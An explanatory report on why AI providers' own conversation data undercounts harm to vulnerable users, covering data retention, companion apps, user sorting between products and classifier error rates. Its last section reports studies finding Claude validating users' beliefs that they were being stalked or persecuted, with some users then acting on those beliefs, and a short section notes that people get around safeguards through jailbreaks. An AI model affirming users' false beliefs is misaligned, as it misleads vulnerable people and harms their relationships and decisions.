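# Harm to vulnerable users that large AI providers cannot see: user sorting and monitoring across AI products

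## What each AI provider can and cannot see

The companies that run the largest AI chatbots estimate how often chatbot conversations harm users by analysing conversations on their own services, which carry only part of what people say to AI systems. Suppose a sixteen-year-old uses ChatGPT for chemistry homework and later tells a character on a companion app that she wants to die. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has a record of only the homework conversation, and the two companies don't ordinarily combine their records. If OpenAI counted the teenagers in distress on its service, it would therefore miss her.

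In a survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, most children who had tried an AI companion had also used an AI assistant. *Talking to machines* reports that 78% of the 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 surveyed in February and March 2026 had used an assistant and 8% had used a companion. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 79% had used at least one of the two. Together, these figures imply that roughly 7% had used both, though not necessarily in the same month. Half of the children who had used an assistant had done so for personal or social reasons, such as talking about their feelings, so the chemistry student might just as well have confided in ChatGPT.

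### Products and terms

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot sold for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A companion app is a chatbot built for friendship, romance or role-play, such as Character.AI or Replika. Both kinds of product use a model, the trained program that produces the text, and the lab that developed the model may be a different company from the one that runs the product. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot see how it is used. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

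People do not use AI products only for their advertised purposes. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define a companion by its use, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. That definition is arguably better for studying relationships, but the product matters more for tracing records, because the transcript goes to whoever runs the product, however it is used.

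A vulnerable user is a person at higher risk of harm from AI conversations, for example because of mental illness, isolation or young age. Telemetry is the usage data that a provider collects from its own service, including automated classification of conversations. Ecosystem harm is the total harm to users across all AI products. Sorting is the tendency of people with different levels of risk to end up on different products. Because of sorting, one provider's telemetry can be a poor guide to ecosystem harm.

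### A lab's own chatbot

In a product like ChatGPT, one company trains the model, runs the service and keeps the transcript. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay on the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It may also keep "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

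Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes similar rules for deleted chats, but when the company's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it also keeps a de-identified copy for up to five years.

A lab can therefore examine months of one person's conversations under one account, unless the person has deleted them. Staff could not read millions of chats, so labs use models to read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the company's own tool, Anthropic Insights. Researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Claude answers these questions for a sample of conversations. The tool then groups the open-ended answers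 by similarity and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers receive counts and descriptions of the groups, never the conversations.

Outsiders see only the data a lab releases. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes data on real-world AI use as "concentrated in a handful of labs" and reports a first attempt to widen access. In a pilot that year, teams at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations and received only aggregate results. The Oxford study, on how people feel while using Claude, came closest to addressing harm. The other two covered collaboration and coding productivity. Anthropic excluded all data from business customers who use Claude through its API, so the pilot could not show anything about companion apps built on Claude.

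### A companion app that calls a lab's model

An app's operator can rent a model from a lab instead of running its own. The app sends each message to the lab through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's, and displays the reply. Both companies therefore handle the text of the conversation. The operator has the user's account, the companion's persona and as much history as it chooses to store, while the data the lab keeps depends on the contract.

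By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Customers whom OpenAI approves for "zero data retention" can have the content excluded, and are then responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not retain API conversations by default unless a feature needs storage, its safety systems flag the content, or the customer uses one of its "Covered Models". These include Claude Fable 5.2, for which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period from June 2026. If a companion app uses one of the other Claude models, Anthropic might keep almost no record of its conversations. If the operator uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, and any retained text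 stays in Amazon's environment.

Whether a provider monitors conversations is separate from whether it stores them. OpenAI checks API traffic for abuse as it passes through and can block an individual end user. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. A provider may therefore detect an alarming message when it is sent but lack the stored conversations needed to count similar ones later.

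The provider may also be unable to tell who is writing. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that apps attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled code that stays the same for one user, but OpenAI does not require it. Anthropic lets apps attach a profile ID for a similar purpose. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests from apps to model providers, warns its customers that requests without an identifier all reach the provider under a single account-level identity. A provider could then read fifty disturbing conversations without knowing whether they came from fifty people or one. Even a good identifier does not include the user's age or medical history. If the chemistry student's companion app ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would receive both sets of her conversations but still have no ready way to connect them.

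Outsiders can try the app, but they may not know whose model it uses. eSafety had to use a legal notice to ask for the names of the models behind four companion apps, and published only the types of model.

### A companion app that runs its own model

When an operator hosts the model itself, no lab receives the conversation. The four companies that answered eSafety were Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. Each ran several models between July and September 2025, the period their answers cover. The first four columns of the table below show the make-up of each app's models, and the fifth shows the share of models on which the operator checked users' prompts for self-harm.

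| App | Proprietary | Commercial, unmodified | Commercial, fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned | Self-harm checks on prompts | Dedicated safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | 0% | 52% | 15% | 100% | 37 |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | 0% | 33% | 6.5 |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | 0% | 17% | 50% | 0 |
| Chub AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A community fine-tuned model is one that members of an open platform such as Hugging Face have trained further for a particular purpose and shared. The percentages count models, not conversations, so a model that handles most of an app's traffic counts the same as one that handles hardly any. The "commercial" label also doesn't show whether a model ran on a lab's servers or the app's own. A third of Chai's models were of kinds that eSafety did not expect the company to check.

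The operators have the transcripts. Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they used individual and collective chat histories to fine-tune their models, and Chai's *Privacy Policy* confirms that the company stores conversation data in its own systems. But operators do not necessarily check the transcripts for signs of harm. Chub AI did not look for self-harm in prompts on any of its models. Chai said that it avoids sentiment analysis, the automated detection of positive or negative feeling in text, because it considers the technique unsuited to fiction. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Those counts probably depend on the size of each app and the ease of reporting at least as much as on the amount of harm.

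Even a single app's records can be spread across companies. Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its models and run that model's safety mechanisms. The partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

If such an app runs a downloaded open-weight model, the model's developer sees none of this. Researchers and the public see little more unless a regulator compels companies to answer questions. Even then, the answers may not be verified. eSafety, for example, did not run technical tests to check what the four companies reported.

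### A jailbroken conversation on a hosted service

A jailbreak changes what the model will write, but not who stores the conversation. Someone who gets around the safety rules in Claude or ChatGPT is still using the provider's service, so the provider keeps the text on its usual terms, or for longer if a classifier flags it. An app's operator also keeps whatever it normally stores.

Some evidence suggests that a lab can find such conversations in bulk. Before Anthropic passed results to the three outside teams in its 2026 pilot, it redacted descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. By Anthropic's count, this affected between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters (groups of similar conversations) that it reviewed in each study, and between 3.0% and 4.3% of the conversations. These figures are not jailbreak rates. Claude wrote the cluster descriptions, and Anthropic warns that they sometimes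 "assume the worst". The outside teams could study what users had attempted but not the redacted methods.

Jailbreaks can still obscure what a conversation means. If a user writes a story in which a character plans a suicide, a classifier has to tell whether the user is writing fiction or describing their own plans, and it could mistake either one for the other.

### A model on the user's own computer

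A person with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and talk to it with no app operator or other company in between. The conversation is stored only on that computer, if the software saves it at all. The model's developer may know how many times the file has been downloaded, but not who talks to the model or about what. Outsiders learn of the conversation only if the user describes it or somebody later examines the computer.

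Conversations with open-weight models can still be recorded, because people also use these models through companion apps and commercial hosts, which can keep logs like any other company.

### Three meanings of "invisible to the lab"

A lab can miss a harmful conversation because no record exists, because another company holds the record, or because the lab holds the record but does not recognise the harm.

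Usually no record exists when a model runs on a home computer, and records on hosted services can also disappear over time. An API log that OpenAI deletes after 30 days cannot help a family that asks questions in the third month. With companion apps, another company typically holds the records. These companies vary widely, from Character.AI, which has 37 safety staff, to Chub AI, which has none. Somebody could in principle consult their records, but the lab cannot do so by improving its own telemetry.

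Unrecognised harm is the easiest of the three to overlook, because the lab appears to have all the information it needs. But users often do not say when something is wrong. In the Australian survey, 47% of the children who had used an assistant or companion said it had at some point made them feel something negative. eSafety reports that 4% of those children told the chatbot about it every time, 6% most times and 35% sometimes. Harm is also inherently hard to identify from a transcript. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one, and a transcript shows neither alternative.

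Automated reading can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic cautions that requiring Claude to name a problem in every conversation will overstate how often things go wrong, and it advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because researchers cannot read the conversations behind the categories. The outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read themselves. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which is less casual and includes less creative writing.

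## How user sorting distorts a provider's estimate of harm

A provider that recognised every harmful conversation on its own service would still know about only part of the harm that occurs across all AI products. How much this matters depends on whether the provider wants to estimate the level of harm (the number of people harmed across these products), the average rate (the share of vulnerable users who are harmed), or the trend (whether harm is rising or falling). Telemetry can give a misleading estimate of each, but under different conditions.

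### Level, average rate and trend

A provider's count of harm understates the total across AI products whenever someone is harmed on a product the provider does not run. This would be true even without user sorting, and it applies to the market leader too. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them.

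A provider with a tenth of the market could still correctly measure the average rate of harm among vulnerable users across all products, because that rate is a proportion. Its telemetry understates the rate only if vulnerable users come to harm more often on other products, and overstates it if they come to harm less often there. If the provider divides by all its users instead of the vulnerable ones, sorting alone can cause an error. Suppose that one in a hundred users of an assistant is vulnerable, compared with one in ten users of a companion app, and that 1% of vulnerable users come to harm on each product. Then one in 10,000 assistant users comes to harm, compared with one in 1,000 app users, although neither product is more dangerous for a given person.

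A provider's telemetry can show the trend in total harm correctly even when it gets the level and the rate wrong. If the provider consistently sees two-thirds of all harm and its count falls by a tenth, total harm has also fallen by a tenth. The trend becomes unreliable when the share the provider sees changes, which can happen when a safety restriction pushes users to other products.

Epidemiologists call the general problem selection bias. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, note that platform data cover only active users and lack a population denominator. They compare studying AI's health effects with such data to studying the effects of smoking "using only data from cigarette purchasers". One provider's telemetry is narrower still, like the customer records of a single cigarette brand. Hospital researchers face a similar problem.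 *Healthcare utilization is a collider* explains that any study of electronic health records selects its participants by their use of health care.

### A worked example

Ecosystem harm is the sum, over all products, of the number of vulnerable users (V) multiplied by the share of them who come to harm (h):

ecosystem harm = V₁h₁ + V₂h₂ + … + Vₙhₙ

A data source's coverage is the harm it detects divided by this sum. Harm counts only if the product causes it, as in Knox and colleagues' definition, so the number of distressed conversations does not measure h directly.

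In this invented example, 900 of 1,000 vulnerable users use an assistant on which 1% come to harm, and the other 100 use companion apps on which 5% do. Nine people are therefore harmed on the assistant and five on the apps, for a total of 14. If the assistant's provider detects all nine, its coverage is 9/14, or 64%. If it detects only six, its coverage is 43%. Even if it detected all nine, it would estimate the average rate of harm at 1%, when the true rate is 1.4%. Knowing that it had 90% of the vulnerable users would not help much, because scaling up from nine cases would give an estimate of only ten, compared with the actual 14.

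Suppose the provider adds a restriction that cuts the assistant's harm rate from 1% to 0.8%, and 200 of its vulnerable users leave for the apps. On average, 5.6 of the 700 who stay come to harm, as do 15 of the 300 now on the apps. The provider's count has fallen from 9 to 5.6, but the total has risen from 14 to 20.6, so its coverage has dropped to 27%.

The restriction itself accounts for just over half of the fall in the provider's count. Cutting the rate by 0.2 percentage points for 900 people prevents 1.8 cases. The other 1.6 cases disappear from the count because 200 people, each with a 0.8% risk, are no longer on the service. The provider could work out this split from its own records, but it could not learn from them what happened to the people who left.

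Far fewer than 200 people need to move to cancel the gain. If m people move to the apps, the total is:

(900 − m) × 0.008 + (100 + m) × 0.05 = 12.2 + 0.042m

If no one moved, the restriction would reduce the total from 14 to 12.2. Each person who moves goes from a 0.8% risk to a 5% risk, which adds 0.042 to the total. This cancels the reduction of 1.8 when m reaches 1.8/0.042, or about 43 people, which is less than 5% of the assistant's vulnerable users.

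In general, the break-even share of the assistant's vulnerable users is the fall in the assistant's harm rate divided by the gap between the apps' rate and the assistant's new rate. This share doesn't depend on how many people already use the apps. A more effective restriction raises it. If the restriction cut the assistant's rate to 0.5%, 100 people would have to move to the apps before the gain disappeared.

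Displacement can also make a provider's record look worse than it should. If the apps in the original example closed and all 100 of their users moved to the assistant and were harmed at its 1% rate, the assistant's count would rise from nine to ten, while total harm would fall from 14 to ten.

### Where the people who leave go

The rise to 20.6 depends on what happens to the 200 people who leave. The table shows the expected number of people who come to harm under different assumptions about that group, with the apps' existing users still at 5%.

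| What happens after the restriction | On the assistant | On companion apps | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 7.2 | 5 | 0 | 12.2 |
| 200 move to the apps and face a 5% risk | 5.6 | 15 | 0 | 20.6 |
| 200 move to the apps but face only a 1% risk | 5.6 | 7 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 200 move to a safer assistant with a 0.5% risk | 5.6 | 5 | 1 | 11.6 |
| 200 stop using AI and come to no harm | 5.6 | 5 | 0 | 10.6 |

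When 200 people leave, the provider sees 5.6 cases whether the total is as low as 10.6 or as high as 20.6. The total stays at 14 if 1.7% of those who leave come to harm, wherever they end up. This would happen, for example, if 68 of the 200 went to the apps, at a 5% risk, and the rest safely gave up AI.

Journalists and researchers have both described a risk that stricter AI safety rules will push users to laxer products. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that small companion sites are trying to attract users turned away by stricter platforms. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes an invented case in which one lab enforces strict safeguards while its rival quietly loosens its own. "Borderline and malicious users" then move to the rival, and global risk remains high. People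 who want to misuse a model have a strong reason to look for a laxer one, but someone who drifts into talking about their depression with an assistant may not look for a replacement.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on non-consensual sexual imagery, argues that safeguards are still useful when unsafe alternatives exist. It compares them to obstacles to piracy, which steer casual users towards legal sources even though determined people still find illegal copies. If vulnerable users respond in the same way, a restriction would push the most attached users to other products, while most of the others would stay.

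Those who do leave may choose another mainstream product. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a small study of refusals in mental health conversations, one person turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused requests, while others came to accept the refusals. People also leave companion apps because of safety problems. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) deleted a companion on Nomi after two or three weeks because of its "very concerning behaviors".

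Giving up AI may not be harmless either. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied Reddit posts around 30 events in which a platform changed or ended users' relationships with AI companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Community-wide posts cannot show how many individuals came to harm, or whether the share harmed would be above or below 1.7%. But they make it doubtful that the share would be zero among people who were attached to a companion.

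The closest measured parallel comes from social media. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to standalone websites after Reddit restricted the first and banned the second. Between the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after, the number of people posting fell from 80,002 to 38,510 for r/The_Donald and from 18,088 to 2,270 for r/Incels. For total harm to stay the same, harm per person would have had to roughly double for r/The_Donald and rise eightfold for r/Incels. Language became more toxic among r/The_Donald's users, but the changes for r/Incels were mostly not statistically significant.

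These communities had leaders who organised the move, whereas a person alone with a chatbot has none. The harm also fell partly on outsiders. Still, the figures show that many members can drop out when a community is banned, and counting only those who arrive at the new site would miss this.

### Users' own risk and the app's effect

Average posting per person was higher on the new websites than on Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the platforms and found that the people who moved had already been more active than those who didn't, and that their activity fell after the move. The average was higher mainly because of who moved. A high harm rate on companion apps could likewise be mainly due to who uses them.

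This could happen in two ways. People who are already depressed may choose companion apps, which would raise distress among the apps' users even if the apps caused none of it. Or people who choose the apps may be more easily harmed by any chatbot. In that case the apps would cause harm, but an assistant would have harmed the same people just as often.

In the worked example, the break-even of 43 people assumes that those who move take on the apps' 5% risk. If that 5% reflects only how susceptible the apps' existing users are, an ordinary assistant user who moves might still face a risk of about 1%. Each move would add 0.002 to the total, and all 900 would have to leave before the restriction's benefit disappeared. At a 2% risk the break-even would be 150 people, and at 3% about 82. The harm from displacement depends on the risk to the people who move, and the apps' current average may be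 a poor guide to that risk.

Selection can also make an unchanged assistant look safer. Suppose that 100 of the assistant's original 900 vulnerable users have a 5% risk of harm on any product, and the other 800 have a 0.5% risk. Nine people are harmed, as before. If the 100 high-risk users leave for the apps, the assistant's harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but the total number of people harmed across the assistant and the apps is still 14.

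Real data on companion users are hard to interpret for the same reason. Manoli and colleagues found more depression among heavy Replika users than among heavy ChatGPT users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. Both patterns could appear either because companions make people unhappy or because unhappy people seek them out.

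Following the same people over time helps, but does not remove the ambiguity. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start predicted heavier use at follow-up, which went with lower well-being, even after adjustment for initial well-being. Less in-person time with other people explained most of the link. Initial use had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers measured later use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, so the results would look much the same if people who became unhappy had withdrawn from friends and kept using the app.

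*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness on a single-question measure of emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The paper describes its analyses as exploratory.

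Experiments can deal with self-selection by assigning people to products at random. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. This is evidence against a large average effect over three weeks, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm, since 5% of the companion group would have been only four or five people.

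*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study in which 981 people had five-minute daily conversations with ChatGPT, a mainstream assistant. Among those assigned to discuss personal topics, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3%, while those assigned non-personal topics showed almost no change. The fall in preference does not by itself show that users were harmed. Shi and colleagues also argue that emotional support often arises by accident, for example when someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. If so, many vulnerable users never choose a product for emotional reasons, and sorting will be weaker than the products' marketing suggests.

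There is also evidence that the products themselves differ. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) counted an average of 15.1 "red-flag" instances per trial on companion apps and 5.0 on general-purpose assistants. Self-selection cannot explain this difference because the test conditions were identical, but the result does not show that three times as many real users come to harm on companion apps.

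Selection can also create false patterns within one provider's data. If two characteristics both affect whether a person appears in the data, they can seem related when they are not. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the example of hospital patients, among whom unrelated risk factors can appear negatively linked. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn that researchers often accept that selection distorts estimates of how common something is, but wrongly assume that it leaves associations intact.

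An assistant's telemetry could mislead in the same way. Suppose that half of a population of 1,000 people need an assistant for work, and that 20% of each half are lonely. If everyone who needs the assistant for work uses it, and so does every lonely person, the provider would see 500 work users, 100 of them lonely, and 100 other users, all lonely. It might conclude that using the assistant for work protects people from loneliness, even though the two are unrelated in this population.

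### People who use several products

The formula so far assigns each person to one product, but many people use several. Zou found that four in five assistant users had tried a second assistant and about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. In the month before the survey, 85.7% had used ChatGPT and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Zou, who works at the company Profound, notes that platform telemetry does not capture this behaviour across products. The survey covered eight assistants and no companion apps. In a smaller and more tech-savvy sample, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active users used an average of 2.83 platforms each.

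Adding up the providers' figures can therefore count people twice. If 60 of the 100 companion-app users in the worked example also used the assistant, the two totals would add up to 1,060 vulnerable users, although there are only 1,000 people. Two providers could also both count the same person as harmed, or both miss someone whose conversations look mildly worrying on each service but alarming when read together.

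One solution is to count the people who use only the assistant, only the apps, or both, and to estimate a separate harm rate for each group. The rate for people who use both cannot be calculated from the other two. Splitting their time might reduce their exposure to the more dangerous product, or a companion on one of the apps might talk them out of following the assistant's advice to see a doctor.

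People who use several AI products can also move some of their conversations elsewhere without closing an account. Suppose the 200 people in the example keep the assistant for homework or work but take their personal conversations to a companion app. The provider still has 900 vulnerable users and now sees 5.6 cases of harm, a rate of 0.62%. It would conclude that its restriction had cut the risk by 38%, although the risk to people who still confide in the assistant had fallen by only 20%.

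## What the large providers' own data show

The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress in a given week. The news site The Decoder calculated the numbers of people from ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
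|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

One person can appear in more than one row. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added the rows up to nearly three million people, which would be right only if no user appeared twice. With the greatest possible overlap, the total would be 1.2 million. The number of people who talk about suicide over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people do so every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

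To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred on ChatGPT. The post does not give the number of conversations examined or the detection system's error rates. OpenAI calls these conversations "extremely rare", so small differences in measurement can change the results a lot, as it notes. It warns that the estimates may "change materially" and that future figures may not be comparable.

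The estimates measure how many people were in distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed, which depends partly on its replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had made replies that fell short of its standards 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and about 80% less common in those showing emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rates. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of replies falling short if the starting rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%. The standard is also debatable, because clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

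OpenAI has since changed how it looks for these problems. In February 2026, it described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, it reported work on recognising risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. Better detection could raise a later estimate even if users' distress had not changed.

### How common emotional conversations are

Providers have also measured emotional conversations more broadly, and their results depend heavily on the definition. According to United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involve games or role-play. OpenAI's own summary classes 11% of use as "expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration and play. The smaller figures come from sorting messages by topic, and the larger one from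 separating expressing from asking for information and getting something done. The same study could therefore support an estimate that emotional use is about 2% of the total or one several times higher.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning people sought, for example, counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. The *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the sample as 4,459,238 conversations on free and Pro accounts in April 2025.

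Several choices narrowed what Anthropic could find. It removed conversations that mainly produced content, including non-interactive fiction, so it could have missed someone who described their own despair as a short story. It did not study extreme usage or whether Claude reinforced delusions. Claude.ai is for adults, so the results do not describe teenagers. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play, which helps explain why such role-play made up less than 0.1% of conversations. The company warns that usage patterns may be very different on products built for companionship or therapy.

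A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported that in about 6% of conversations, someone asked what to do in their personal life. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found about 38,000 of this kind. More than a third of the 38,000 were about careers or personal finance, and a lonely person who just wanted to chat would not be counted, so the figure does not show that emotional use had doubled.

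### The heaviest users

An average across all users can hide a small group who constantly talk to a chatbot about their feelings. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), from a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for such a group by running 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Five checked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. If a relevant theme appeared, narrower classifiers checked for specific behaviour, such as seeking support or using a pet name.

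The conversations all came from ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with the chatbot. The researchers compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. They then examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English more closely. Most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations for most of these people, but more than half for a small number of them.

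The researchers had checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, but a survey provided some independent support for the classifiers. Among about 400 users who answered the survey and had enough conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often.

The project also included the 28-day randomised trial from which Shi and colleagues drew their finding about people's preference for human support. The trial recruited 2,539 people and counted the 981 who finished as participants. Some had no set topic for their conversations. The researchers also assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, which covers signs of addiction.

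On average, participants finished the trial less lonely but less social. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. People who used it for longer tended to finish lonelier and less social, but they had chosen how much to use it beyond the required five minutes a day. People with less social contact at the start also used it slightly more. After adjustment for usage time, people assigned to either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those assigned to text. However, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users.

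These results come from ordinary volunteers, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly study vulnerable users. If suicidal planning were as common among the 981 participants as among ChatGPT's weekly users, the trial would have included only one or two people with such plans. More than 60% of recruits did not complete the trial, and people in crisis may have been especially likely to drop out.

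### Conversations that could mislead users

Emotional conversations are often harmless or helpful, so their frequency is a poor measure of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring harm by examining Claude's replies and, where possible, what users did next. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values.

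One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude told users they were right to believe that they were being stalked or secretly persecuted. About one conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

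The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some, for example, had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely lower bounds, because someone who later regrets a decision may never mention it to Claude.

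The study analyzed each conversation separately, so it could not track a belief that grew over several weeks. Screening also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, although some of those users might have been vulnerable too.

### How classification errors distort a rare rate

A classifier can miss real cases, and it can also wrongly flag people who do not meet the definition. When a condition is rare, even a tiny rate of wrong flags can produce more false cases than real ones, because almost everyone is a potential false case:

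reported rate = (true rate × share of real cases detected) + ((1 − true rate) × share of other users wrongly flagged)

Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are planning suicide, a true rate of 0.1%. The table shows what four imaginary classifiers would report.

| Real cases detected | Other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 1.09% |
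| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 0.19% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 0.06% |

The classifier that wrongly flags 1% of other users classifies 99% of people correctly, but its estimate is eleven times the true rate. The one that reports 0.10% matches the true rate only because the 100 people it misses are offset by another 100 it wrongly flags.

OpenAI's suicide estimate cannot be as inflated as the 1.09% in the table. If it flagged 0.15% of users in total, it cannot have wrongly flagged more than 0.15%. The true rate could still be well above or below the published one:

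true rate = reported rate × share of flags that are correct ÷ share of real cases detected

If half the flags were correct and the system detected 90% of real cases, the true rate would be about 0.08%. If every flag were correct but the system detected only half the real cases, the true rate would be 0.30%. OpenAI did not publish the share of flags that were correct or the share of real cases detected, though it acknowledges that catching a useful proportion of real cases means accepting some wrong flags.

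The same trade-off applies to Anthropic's classifiers. For the 2025 study of affective conversations, human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and Claude's label for the type of conversation matched theirs 84.3% of the time. That is reasonable support for a figure like 2.9%, but a test of this size provides little information about error rates near one in a thousand. Even if a classifier flagged none of 100 ordinary conversations, its true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, raters would have to check about 30,000 ordinary conversations and find no wrong flags.

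Severity ratings add another source of error. In Sharma and colleagues' validation, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, so a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would count as a near match. They found about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and the 0.076% rate implies that about 1,140 of these were severe. If the model had wrongly rated one in ten of the 6,060 moderate conversations as severe, the severe count would include about 600 mistakes. Severe cases that the model rated too low would offset some of these. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

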